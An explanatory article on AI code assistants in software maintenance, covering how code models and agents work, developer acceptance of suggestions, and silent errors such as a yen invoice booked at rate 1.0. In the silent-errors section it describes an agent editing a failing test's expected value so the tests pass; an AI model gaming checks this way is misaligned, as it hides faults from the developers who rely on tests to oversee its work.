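# AI code assistants in software maintenance: productivity, silent errors and oversight

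## Software maintenance and the tools that write code

Software maintenance is the work of changing a program that people already use. Programs need maintenance because people find faults, the devices and services around a program change, and users ask for features the first version lacked. IEEE's overview *Software maintenance* puts this work at 60 to 80 per cent of a system's lifetime cost.

AI code assistants use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write or change code. Since 2022, developers have used them for a growing share of maintenance, from completing a line of code to preparing a whole change for approval. The assistants produce code far faster than a person can type it. People then have to check that code, and some faults cause no visible problem when they are introduced.

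### Four kinds of maintenance

Engineers usually sort maintenance into four kinds, and the lending system of a public library can supply an example of each.

Corrective maintenance fixes faults. If the library's website charges a fine on a book returned on its due date, a developer corrects the calculation. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program working when its surroundings change, as when a new phone operating system breaks the barcode scanner in the library's app and a developer has to update the app. Perfective maintenance improves a program or adds to it, for example with a button readers have requested for renewing all their loans at once. Preventive maintenance reduces the risk of future problems. If the website, the app and the desk terminals each have their own copy of the rule for fines, a developer may merge the copies so that a later change to the rule cannot miss one. This is called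 refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing the program's behaviour.

Repair seems to be the smaller part of software maintenance. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* gives the usual textbook split as 50 per cent perfective, 25 per cent adaptive, 21 per cent corrective and 4 per cent preventive, but warns that these numbers rest on studies from the early 1980s and probably no longer hold. *Software Operations and Maintenance*, guidance on cost estimates from the US Government Accountability Office, gives no percentages but says that help desk support and perfective work often make up most of the effort once a program is in use. It describes adding a capability as similar to a small development project, whose cost depends on the same factors. The estimate of 60 to 80 per cent therefore includes a lot of new functionality as well as bug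 fixes.

The difficulty of maintenance depends largely on the state of the code and documentation that earlier developers left. GAO says that rigorous testing before release leaves fewer faults to correct later, and that good documentation makes a program easier to debug and modify. Many organisations have neither. IEEE describes decades-old "legacy" systems that often lack automated tests, complete documentation and consistent conventions, which makes every change risky. Programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, still process billions of financial transactions.

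### The path of one bug fix

Suppose a reader complains about a library fine. Someone on the staff opens an issue, which is an entry in the project's shared list of problems and requests. Large or regulated organisations add formal steps. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference work on software engineering, describes a process in which such a complaint becomes a change request and engineers estimate which parts of the system the change would affect. An authorised person or board then accepts, modifies, defers or rejects the request. There is usually also an emergency process, in which engineers make the fix first and complete the formal steps afterwards.

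A developer takes on the issue and, after some searching, finds the line responsible:

`if return_date >= due_date: charge_fine()`

The sign `>=` means "on or after", so a book returned on its due date counts as late. The developer changes it to `>`, which means "after". She does this on a branch, a separate line of work where unfinished edits don't affect her colleagues' work. She then records the edit as a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description, which the team can reverse later.

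The next step is automated testing. A test is a small program that runs part of the main program and compares the result with an answer set in advance. An existing test might check that returning a book one day late incurs a fine. The developer adds another to check that returning a book on its due date does not. The developer then runs the whole set, because a fix in one place can break something that used to work elsewhere. Engineers call this regression testing, and IEEE treats a well-kept set of tests as a precondition for changing a program safely.

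When the tests pass, the developer opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes submitted for review. A colleague reads the changed lines and either asks for modifications or approves them. Once they are approved, one of the two merges the branch into the main code. The library's readers get the correction only when the team packages the main code into a release, a numbered version with a list of changes, and installs it. If the release causes problems, the team can go back to the previous version.

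The change in this example takes one keystroke. Nearly all the effort goes into finding the line, confirming the library's rule, and checking that nothing else depended on the old behaviour.

### How a code model works

A code model is a language model trained on text that includes a large amount of program code. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. In training, engineers first adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit real code, then adjust them further until its output follows instructions and solves programming tasks. The code publicly available online made this training practical.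 *Generative AI in Software Development*, a report by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and security databases, traces the present tools to IntelliCode Compose, a 2020 system trained on 1.2 billion lines of code in several programming languages.

In the library's faulty line, the model gives a high probability to `>` and to `>=` after `if return_date`, since both are common in date comparisons, and almost none to a comma. Which of the two is more probable depends on the rest of the text the model receives. A comment above the line with the words "no fine on the due date" shifts the odds, as does a similar comparison elsewhere in the project. How much of a project a tool can take in at once therefore matters. Early assistants worked from a single file, and eu-LISA attributes a substantial gain in accuracy to the later move to the full repository, the project's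 complete store of code.

An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. Some of the text the model produces is commands, such as an instruction to open a file or run the tests. A surrounding program carries out each command and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the input for the next edit. An agent can therefore correct many of its own mistakes, provided that something in the project produces an error message.

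### From typing to reviewing

Code completion predates language models, and eu-LISA dates it back at least 30 years, to editors that suggested command names based on the programming language's grammar. Today's autocomplete tools propose the next words or lines as a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each proposal. GitHub, the site where a large share of the world's developers store code and coordinate their work, launched GitHub Copilot in June 2022. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, identify Copilot as the first widely used autocomplete tool built on a language model. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and developers soon began asking chatbots programming questions and pasting the answers into their editors.

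Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, the agent reads the project's code, changes several files and runs the tests, and the developer watches, steps in where necessary and approves the edits. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Code as a research preview in February of that year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company's own staff work, reports that the amount of code per engineer had been flat since 2021 and began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code and engineers no longer had to copy and paste its suggestions.

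Autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished change for review, followed within months. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that a developer can assign an issue to, as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts the result in a draft pull request. It then notifies the developer, who can merge the change or ask for revisions. In the case of the library fine, she would assign the complaint to the agent and get back a one-character edit and perhaps a new test.

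Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, write that autonomous agents, unlike assistants inside the editor, need no continuous guidance, work across the whole codebase, break a task into steps, and contribute mainly through pull requests. The line between interactive and autonomous agents is less clear. Demirer and colleagues, who call them "sync" and "async" agents, point out that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. In practice, interactive and autonomous use differ in the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

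For each step between a line of code and a release, Demirer and colleagues also set down what the AI does and what remains with the developer:

| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing lines of code | Developer, with AI help | AI, under review | AI, with or without review |
| Editing whole files | Developer | AI, under review | AI, with or without review |
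| Making commits | Developer | Developer, with AI help | AI, with or without review |
| Preparing pull requests | Developer | Developer, with AI help | AI, with or without review |
| Managing projects and releases | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A developer using autocomplete still composes the program and judges each suggestion of a line or a few lines as it appears, whereas one using an autonomous agent may see nothing until the whole change is ready. For any step that the AI performs subject to review, Demirer and colleagues set useful output at min(a, φh), where a is the amount the AI generates, h is the time the developer spends on review, and φ is the amount of AI output that can be reviewed per unit of time. If an agent opens ten pull requests in a morning and the developer has time to review four, the useful output is four. Better models raise φ, because cleaner code takes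 less time to check. The formula generously assumes that software teams use only the code they have reviewed, but a hurried developer could merge the other six pull requests unread.

Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review Claude's work instead of typing code, and one employee reported that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. The company also expects human review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude generates it.

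### How much code AI writes

By late 2026 AI code assistants are in common use. In a 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. A survey of software engineers by the company Cortex, cited by eu-LISA, found that 85 per cent used AI assistants to write new code, 73 per cent for refactoring, and about 60 per cent for tests and documentation. Refactoring is maintenance by definition, and much of the new code must be too, since so much perfective work is done on programs already in use. Surveys of this kind count everyone who uses a tool at all and do not measure how much of the resulting code came from it.

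The most detailed public figures on how much code AI writes come from Anthropic. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The latest figure is in the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic states there that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

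The share is easier to interpret than the multiple. Anthropic had put the increase at eight times the 2024 level for the second quarter of 2026, and a jump from eight to 45 in one quarter is hard to explain by a change in how people work. Part of the jump may come from the counting, because the earlier figure describes the typical engineer and the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents at once can raise considerably. Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Demirer and colleagues, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, likewise find that releases rise far less than the volume of code.

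Anthropic is also not a typical employer of programmers. It makes the tool, its staff can use new models before the public, and its codebase is only a few years old. A bank with forty-year-old COBOL and few automated tests is in a very different position, so the company's 90 per cent figure is better evidence of what is possible than of what is usual. The figure also gives every line equal weight, so a line that any competent developer would have written the same way counts as much as one that decides whether the library fines people on the due date.

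## Routine completion and new logic

Suppose the developer at the library is adding a monthly report of late returns. Six other functions in the file start with the same call to open the database, and when she types its first letters, autocomplete suggests the rest. She can see that the suggestion is right because it matches the other six. A few lines later, autocomplete just as readily suggests the line that compares the return date with the due date, but nothing in the file shows whether a book returned on its due date is late.

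The database call is routine completion, meaning generated code whose correct form follows from the surrounding code, so a reviewer can check it at a glance. The date comparison is new logic, meaning generated code that decides something the surrounding code leaves open. A reviewer cannot check it without knowing which rule the library is meant to follow.

Routine completion and new logic also differ in how long checking takes compared with writing. Checking the database call takes about a second, while typing it takes perhaps ten. To check the date comparison, the developer has to find out the library's rule, perhaps by asking the loans desk, and she would have had to do the same to write the line herself. The assistant saves her only the typing, which was a small part of the work.

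The length of the code and the kind of tool don't determine whether a change is routine completion or new logic. An autonomous agent can produce hundreds of lines of routine completion, and autocomplete can add new logic with a single character.

### Cases at the boundary

Renaming a function can take many edits, but they are routine. If the developer renames `charge_fine` to `charge_late_fee` and 40 places in the program call it, an agent has to edit 40 lines, perhaps in 25 files. Once she has chosen the name, each of those lines has exactly one correct form. She doesn't need to read them all, because she can search for any remaining uses of the old name, and in many languages the program won't build if one call is wrong. But some programs assemble function names from pieces of text while they run. A search can miss calls made this way, and only someone who knows the program would think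 to look for them.

The due-date rule is only one character long, but it is new logic because `>` and `>=` are both valid code. If a comment states the rule, or a test already covers a book returned on its due date, the right character follows from the surrounding code and the line becomes routine completion. A team can therefore turn some of its new logic into routine completion by writing its rules down in comments or tests.

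Boilerplate, the standard code that most programs of a kind contain in nearly the same form, is harder to classify. A lending library in Auckland might run a 30-line job that emails loan reminders every morning. The job opens a connection, goes through a list of loans, sends the messages and closes the connection, all in the usual way. One line sets a waiting time of 30, which means seconds in some software libraries and milliseconds in others. Another takes today's date from a server on universal time, so the date is a day behind until around noon in Auckland. It seems best to classify each decision in the code rather than the block as a whole. The job then has 28 lines of routine completion and two of new logic, which are easy to overlook among the 28 correct lines.

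Now suppose the developer asks for a fix to the rule for books "in the same way as for journals", and the function for journals is wrong. The surrounding code makes the expected form clear, and she can see at a glance that the new code matches it. But the match shows only that the two functions are consistent, not that they are correct. The fix is, strictly speaking, new logic, but she can't tell that from her screen, and whenever she treats a line as routine she is trusting that the code around it is correct.

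Code that is correct in its original context can also be wrong in a new one. Programs often store several yes-or-no facts in one number, so a library record might use 1 for overdue, 2 for reserved and 3 for both. The operator `|` merges two such numbers without counting any fact twice, whereas `+` adds them. Both operators give 3 when combining 1 and 2. But if an overdue book is marked overdue again, `|` leaves the value at 1, while `+` changes it to 2, which means reserved.

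Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding in a Bubble?*, gave four models a function that used `+` and a project that needed `|`. All four kept the plausible but wrong `+`, although GPT-4o supplied the correct operator when the researchers left it blank or replaced it with a minus sign. Across 3,683 faults of this type, the best of the four, Kimi-K2, resolved 52.47 per cent, and success dropped to about 27 per cent where the mismatch lay in a function's internal logic. These models are old by now, but the example shows how small the difference can be between a fault that a model corrects and one that it copies.

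Some code is as easy to check as routine completion even though the surrounding code doesn't determine what it should look like. Suppose the catalogue search is slow and an agent writes a much faster method. The new method is hard to write, but the developer can run it and the old one on ten thousand past searches and compare the results. When deciding whether to use AI, I would go by how easy the code is to check and treat the new method like routine completion.

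### Acceleration and exploration

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, work on small tasks with an early version of GitHub Copilot. The programmers used it in two ways. In acceleration, the programmer already knows the next step and accepts a suggestion to get there faster. In exploration, she is unsure how to proceed, so she describes what she wants in a comment, looks through several proposals and runs the one she picks.

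Acceleration and exploration describe the programmer's state of mind, while routine completion and new logic describe the code. Acceleration therefore doesn't always go with routine completion, or exploration with new logic. Someone who has never drawn a chart in Python will explore, even though the code she needs is standard and she can check it by looking at the chart.

The more worrying mismatch is when developers work in acceleration mode on new logic. Barke and colleagues found that programmers in acceleration checked suggestions by "pattern matching", looking for the function names they expected and for familiar structures such as a loop or a condition. One described comparing each suggestion with a picture in his mind. A developer who expects a date comparison followed by a charge will find both, but may overlook a mix-up between `>` and `>=` because they look so similar.

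Suggestions can also help with new logic. One participant noticed that Copilot had added a check that two chat users were distinct, and said he probably wouldn't have remembered to include it on a first attempt.

### When generated code is worth it

The choice between generating code and writing it by hand comes down to expected cost. Let c be the time it takes to check the generated code, p the chance that it contains a fault, q the share of faults that checking misses, r the time to repair a fault that checking finds, and L the loss from a fault that gets through. With AI, the expected cost is

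c + p(1 − q)r + pqL

Writing by hand takes time h, which includes the author's own checks, and carries its own chance of a fault, p′. The expected cost is then

h + p′(1 − q)r + p′qL

The developer should use the AI if the first total is smaller. Suppose one task is to write a log line, which records an event in a file that developers check when something goes wrong. Another is to write a billing rule for what the library owes a reader who paid for a lost book and then found it. All the inputs below are assumed, and only illustrate how the decision rule works.

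| Quantity | Log line (seconds) | Billing rule (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking generated code, c | 3 | 20 |
| Writing by hand, h | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of a fault with AI, p | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a fault by hand, p′ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Share of faults missed, q | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Repair, r | 20 | 30 |
| Loss from a missed fault, L | 600 | 2,400 |
| Expected cost with AI | 4.6 | 168 |
| Expected cost by hand | 20.8 | 134 |

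For the log line, using the AI is clearly better than typing by hand, even if the estimates are poor. The chance of a fault in the generated line would have to rise from 2 per cent to about 23 per cent before typing it by hand became the better choice.

For the billing rule, the AI saves 40 minutes of work and still loses. Of its 168 minutes, 144 come from the last term, the faults that nobody notices. Rearranging the two formulas makes the trade clearer. The AI is cheaper when

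h − c > (p − p′)[(1 − q)r + qL]

The left side is the time saved, and the right side is the extra chance of a fault multiplied by the average time lost to a fault. For the billing rule, the left side is 40 minutes and the right side is 74 minutes.

Better checking narrowly reverses the choice. If q falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the AI route takes 97 minutes and the handwritten route 99. The two routes take equal time when q is about 0.16. Halving q saves 71 minutes on the AI route, so a developer committed to using AI should be willing to spend up to 71 extra minutes on checks that achieve this. If she can still write the rule by hand, the limit is 37 minutes, beyond which writing by hand with ordinary checks takes less time.

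The weakest assumption is that q is the same on both routes. An author who has spent an hour working out the rule may notice faults that someone reading finished code for 20 minutes would miss. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, would widen the difference. If q were 0.15 for the handwritten rule and 0.3 for the generated one, the comparison would be 99 minutes against 168. But an author who has misunderstood the rule will probably misunderstand it again when she checks her own work, and a second reader might not.

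### Completing code that already contains faults

The log line in the table is unlikely to contain a fault because it is short and conventional. Short suggestions can still go wrong much more often, because the surrounding code that makes a model more likely to follow the project's names and layout also makes it more likely to repeat the project's faults.

Early experiments showed the effect in models that are now obsolete. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, collected 16,899 past single-statement faults from Java projects. They gave Codex, the model behind the first version of Copilot, the code leading up to each fault and compared its next line with both the faulty statement and the later correction. Most completions matched neither. Among those that did match, the known fault appeared up to twice as often as the known fix. Codex also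 gave the two about the same probability, so its confidence didn't help distinguish them. Adding explanatory comments to the code improved the ratio of fixes to faults, as one would expect if Codex had lacked information about the programmer's intent.

That design covers only places where a person had already made a mistake, and these are presumably harder than average. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, introduced the faults themselves. They took the opening lines of correct solutions to programming exercises, swapped one operator for its opposite, such as `+` for `-`, and asked models to finish the program. The model CodeGen-2B passed the tests 54.9 per cent of the time with the correct opening and 3.1 per cent with the altered one, below its 9.3 per cent from the problem description alone. Part of this drop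 occurred because the model had to continue from the altered line and could not correct it. When the researchers added a step that rewrote suspicious lines first, the rate rose only to 24.9 per cent.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, repeated the exercise with seven models and 546 documented faults from open-source Java projects. Each model saw the code before the faulty line and wrote the next line. On average, 151 completions were closer to the correct line, 149 were closer to the faulty one, and the rest resembled neither. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar balance. Models wrote 2.62 correct completions for every faulty one on variable declarations, which tend to be simple. On calls to other functions, they wrote more than two faulty completions for each correct one.

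Of the faulty completions, 44.44 per cent were identical to the historical fault, and for GPT-4o the share was 82.61 per cent. Memorisation of training data seems to explain why the models reproduced particular faults word for word, but not why they did so badly in these places. When Guo and colleagues tested a newer collection of faults, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, only about a fifth of GPT-4o's faulty completions were exact copies. Correct and faulty lines were still almost equally common, at 28.54 and 29.86 per cent. Because a single line cannot run on its own, Guo and colleagues scored the lines by similarity of text, so some completions counted as faulty may have worked.

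None of this separates the influence of the surrounding code from the difficulty of the task. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does so using commented-out code, which developers have disabled but left in the file. Such code has no effect on the program, but a model still reads it. The researchers had Copilot and Cursor, another AI code editor, fill 1,000 gaps in Python files, both with and without a faulty piece of commented-out code nearby. The faulty piece raised the number of defects by more than 20 per cent on average and by up to 58.17 per cent, while sound commented-out code had a much weaker effect. Deleting half of the faulty piece did not remove its influence, and an instruction to ignore it cut defects by at most 21.84 per cent. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded.

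Newer autocomplete tools use more context. Next-edit suggestions, which editors introduced in 2025, propose changes elsewhere in a file or in other files, based partly on what the developer has just viewed and edited. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, tested the open model behind the Zed editor in scenarios designed to expose security faults. After a developer had recently written an unsafe database query, the model repeated the unsafe form in 33 of 100 runs, although the code at the cursor used a safe one. When a developer typed a password into the code and then undid the edit, the model proposed the password again every time. The tool had kept the deleted password in its record of recent edits, and the model used it as evidence of what the developer intended.

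The best evidence on current models comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed part of a function from real C and C++ projects, at places that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. An agent then had to write the missing part from a short description. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safeguard and one where it did not. The researchers then ran the completed code on an input known to trigger the flaw.

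All five agents, including those running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did worse when the similar code was flawed. The share of secure results fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91 to 42 per cent. In a separate set of 96 web programming tasks, flawed neighbouring programs that were unrelated to the task lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4 points. Flawed code thus had far more influence where the agent had to read the surrounding code to do its work, as it does in most maintenance.

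In the web tasks, correct neighbouring code raised the same share by 4.4 points. This is how routine completion should work. The benefit appears hard to keep without the harm, because telling the agents to follow the project's style strengthened both and warning them not to copy bugs weakened both.

The agents had the relevant knowledge. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review their own flawed code, they identified the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases. When asked separately to explain the code, they pointed to similarly flawed code elsewhere in 76.5 per cent of cases. They rarely gave warnings unprompted, and GPT-6 Astra gave none. Asking for a review is therefore an easy way to lower q for faults of this kind. It should help much less with the library's due date because, unlike a missing memory check, a misread lending rule isn't visible in the code.

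These results concern security flaws, and the researchers chose tasks for which similar code existed elsewhere in the project. Such code is fairly common, since 253 of the 804 past flaws they screened had a close enough match.

### Which suggestions developers accept

Developers reject most autocomplete suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at the business data company ZoomInfo, where developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, cite a similar rejection rate of roughly 70 per cent.

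These numbers are not error rates. A developer may reject correct code because it arrives at a bad moment or is too long. Barke and colleagues observed one programmer dismiss a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, too little time to find out whether it worked. Developers also accept suggestions they know are slightly wrong, because correcting a name is quicker than typing the line.

Jiang and colleagues examined 66,329 logged suggestions at a large technology company to see what distinguished the accepted ones. Acceptance was higher for developers and projects with a record of accepting suggestions, when suggestions came at longer intervals, when less code preceded the cursor, and in older versions of the editor. The editor result is odd if acceptance reflects quality, because the company's newer editors tended to come with newer models, but the older versions may have had different users.

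A small neural network used features like these to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion that had not yet appeared on screen, with 92.2 per cent accuracy on a balanced sample. The editor version and the developer's past acceptance rate were among the most important inputs. A language model asked directly for the same prediction was right about half the time, no better than chance. If a developer's habits predict her decision this well, her decision to accept a suggestion can carry only limited information about whether a particular line is correct.

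Developers' reports of their own habits are consistent with this. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 385 people, 241 of them professional developers, about next-edit suggestions. Although 81.1 per cent were familiar with security problems in the suggestions, only 12.3 per cent said they explicitly checked for them, and 32 per cent said they skimmed the code or rarely examined it closely.

Jiang and colleagues propose using their predictor to hide suggestions that a developer would probably reject. This would spare her many interruptions, but she would still see the kinds of suggestions she usually accepts, including faulty lines that she misses when she reads quickly.

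## Silent errors

Some of the faulty lines that developers accept stop the program within seconds, while others go unnoticed for months. A silent error is a fault that gives no signal when it enters the program. The code runs, the tests pass, and monitoring software sends no automatic alert about anything unusual, such as a sudden rise in failed payments. Most silent errors are eventually discovered, for example when a library user complains about a fine, but by then the program may have produced thousands of wrong results. Studies of AI-written fixes often measure one form of silent error, the plausible-but-wrong patch, which passes the available tests but fails stronger ones.

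A loud failure shows up immediately. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist, the program fails to build or stops with an error message that identifies the line. The developer loses a few minutes, and an agent will often read the message and correct the call without help.

Poorly written code can also be correct. A 300-line function with variables called `x1` and `x2` sets off no alert and is hard to change later, but it contains no silent error because its results are correct.

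Only some security flaws are silent. If an agent deletes the line that checks a password, a test of the login page will probably fail within minutes. But if it builds a search page's database query by pasting in whatever the user typed, the page works for ordinary visitors, and the flaw matters only when an attacker types database commands into the search box.

### An invoice in yen

Suppose a company keeps its accounts in dollars, and its program fetches exchange rates from an outside service:

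```python
def to_dollars(amount, currency):
    rate = rate_service.get(currency)
    return round(amount * rate, 2)
```

When the service is down, the second line raises an exception, which is a signal that an operation has failed. Nothing in the program handles the exception, so the program crashes. A maintainer asks an AI assistant to make the currency conversion stop crashing when the rate service is down, and the model returns this:

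```python
def to_dollars(amount, currency):
    try:
        rate = rate_service.get(currency)
    except ConnectionError:
        rate = 1.0
    return round(amount * rate, 2)
```

The program now tries to fetch the rate and, if the connection fails, uses 1.0 instead. The existing test replaces the service with a stand-in that always answers 0.0067, an assumed rate for the yen:

```python
def test_to_dollars():
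    rate_service.get = lambda currency: 0.0067
    assert to_dollars(10_000, "JPY") == 67.00
```

The test passes because the stand-in never fails, so the test never reaches the new line. During the next outage, a supplier's invoice for 10,000 yen arrives, and the program multiplies it by 1.0 and books 10,000 dollars instead of 67. Nobody gets an alert, because the failed connection now produces an ordinary number instead of an error.

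An accountant might still notice the yen invoice. But if the real rate were 1.10 dollars per euro, an invoice for 10,000 euros would enter the books as 10,000 dollars instead of 11,000, which looks normal. Dollar invoices are correct. Once the service recovers, the function gives correct results again, so anyone who tries to reproduce the problem will fail, and the program has kept no record of which invoices used the invented rate.

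The model did what the request literally asked. It also had to decide what the company would want when no rate is available. The code doesn't specify this, so the change added new logic. The company might prefer to use yesterday's rate, hold the invoice until the service returns, or ask a person, and any of these would also have stopped the crash. Although the crash was a nuisance, it kept wrong amounts out of the accounts.

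### How checks make an error loud or silent

The same function could fail loudly at another company. If that company had a test in which the stand-in refuses the connection and the program must not book anything, the test would fail at once. A rule that holds back any invoice ten times larger than the supplier's previous highest would catch the yen invoice on the day of the outage, but not the euro one. A warning in a log file would help only if someone read the log.

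A fault is detected only when the faulty line runs under conditions where it goes wrong and a test, a monitor or a person compares the result with the correct one. Both can take a long time. Suppose the rate service is down 0.1 per cent of the time, about nine hours a year, and the company books ten foreign invoices a day. If each invoice had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of meeting an outage, the chance that all 300 invoices in the first month were correct would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. Real outages come in blocks, so a month without errors is even more likely. Over a year the company should expect three or four wrong bookings, which somebody would still have to notice.

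### Five kinds of silent error

The currency function swallows an exception, meaning it catches the failure signal without passing it on, and then uses an optimistic default, a value that assumes all is well. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives an example that involves no invented number. A function tries to save some data, catches any failure, writes a warning to the log and returns the status "ok" regardless. If a library's website worked this way, a borrower who renewed a loan during a database fault would see a confirmation and then be fined three weeks later. Other programs that rely on the "ok" would also carry on, so one swallowed exception can spread wrong data across several systems.

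A model can also call a real function that does something other than what the task needs. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks()` in a project that needed `selectChunks()`. Both functions exist, so the build could not fail on an unknown name. The developer first thought the problem was a mistake in the data types and, after fixing it, blamed both Copilot and "my poor review skills". A model can also pass the wrong value to a function. In another case, a program was supposed to detect the Caps Lock key, but the model supplied the number that stood for the letter T in that library. The user noticed this error quickly, but a wrong unit in a waiting time, as in the loan-reminder job, could be mistaken for a slow network for years.

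An omitted requirement is hard to notice because the code that was written can all be correct. For example, a library might ask for a button that renews all of a reader's loans except books that someone else has reserved, and the model might build the button without the exception. Every line in the change is correct, and the tests pass unless one of them covers a reserved book. If the same agent wrote the tests from the same incomplete reading of the request, none will. Long conversations make omissions more likely. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a method that filled in default values, then dropped it when the developer asked for the program to handle more types of data. Models sometimes add a requirement instead, as when Copilot sorted a poll's options alphabetically without being asked.

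Many changes have to be made in several linked places, and a model may miss one. If the library extends its grace period and an agent updates the website and the app but not the desk terminals, all three programs run without reporting an error, and a reader's fine depends on where she returns the book. Duplicated code increases the number of places to update, and half of the developers whom Tufano and colleagues interviewed described duplication as a persistent problem with AI-written code. One linked place can also check another, which makes a mismatch visible. Copilot once changed the version number of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in a build script and replaced the checksum, a code for verifying the downloaded file, with an invalid one. The script would have rejected the download.

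The last kind of silent error removes a signal that was working. An agent changes the rule for fines, and a test that expects no charge on the due date fails because the new code charges 50 cents. Either the code or the test must be wrong. An agent whose task is to get the tests to pass can change the expected value from 0 to 50 cents. A developer who later corrects the code will then see the test fail and may conclude that the correction is the mistake.

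### What developers report

Tufano and colleagues found their cases while classifying problems that developers attribute to AI-generated code. Their taxonomy has 87 types of problem and draws on three sources.

The team first searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commit messages that combined a word for fixing, a word for a problem, a phrase assigning blame and the name of one of 17 AI tools, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". This produced 914 commits. Two people read each one, and after removing duplicates, missing commits and false matches, the team kept 230, which yielded 51 types of problem. The team then collected ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to on GitHub and kept the 299 that contained code and an apology from the model, assuming that an apology signalled a mistake. Of the 1,863 exchanges in these conversations, 453 showed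 a real fault, which added 25 types. Interviews with 17 practitioners and three researchers supplied the remaining 11.

The taxonomy sorts problems by what went wrong in the code, so how noticeable each type is remains a matter of judgement. The table roughly sorts nine common types on that basis and gives the number of times each appeared in the three sources.

| Type of problem | Commits | Conversations | Interviews | Usual signal |
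|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function or attribute that doesn't exist | 15 | 47 | 6 | Build error or crash |
| Broken statement structure | 17 | 17 | 1 | Build error |
| Wrong path or missing file | 6 | 23 | 0 | Error when the line runs |
| Wrong function chosen from a library | 8 | 23 | 5 | Often none |
| Wrong values passed to a library function | 16 | 12 | 4 | Often none |
| Unusual case not handled | 13 | 25 | 6 | None until the case occurs |
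| Wrong condition | 11 | 4 | 0 | Often none |
| Inadequate error handling | 12 | 1 | 0 | None until something fails |
| Incomplete feature | 8 | 27 | 9 | None unless someone looks for it |

Errors that stop a program from building or running made up about a quarter of all instances. Functional correctness errors, where the program does the wrong thing, were the largest group at 38.8 per cent and included most of the silent types. Maintainability and readability problems, mainly correct but ugly code, accounted for 11.8 per cent.

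Inadequate error handling appeared 12 times in commits and once in conversations, although the conversations yielded about twice as many faults overall. Wrong conditions show a similar imbalance. One explanation is that developers in conversations report code that fails immediately, and these faults don't cause immediate failures. However, the numbers are small, and broken statements don't fit this explanation because they are obvious immediately but appeared equally often in both.

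None of these counts can show what share of AI faults are silent, because a fault entered the data only after somebody noticed it, and most fixes don't mention that an AI wrote the original code. The interviews give more evidence about faults that people nearly missed. Nineteen of the 20 participants mentioned subtle bugs in valid-looking code that are hard to spot by reading, and 16 had seen code that left out requested features. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, though, and described impressions from memory.

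Research based on programming exercises can also miss errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), first published in December 2025 and since extended to June 2026, reviewed 126 studies. Functional bugs and stability bugs, such as crashes, were reported most often. Among the studies that reported their method, 39 per cent found bugs by running the code, 35 per cent used static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, and 28 per cent relied on people reading the code. Half of the studies used existing public collections of tasks. One of the most popular, HumanEval, has some incorrect tests and others that cover too little, so faulty code can pass and be counted as correct.

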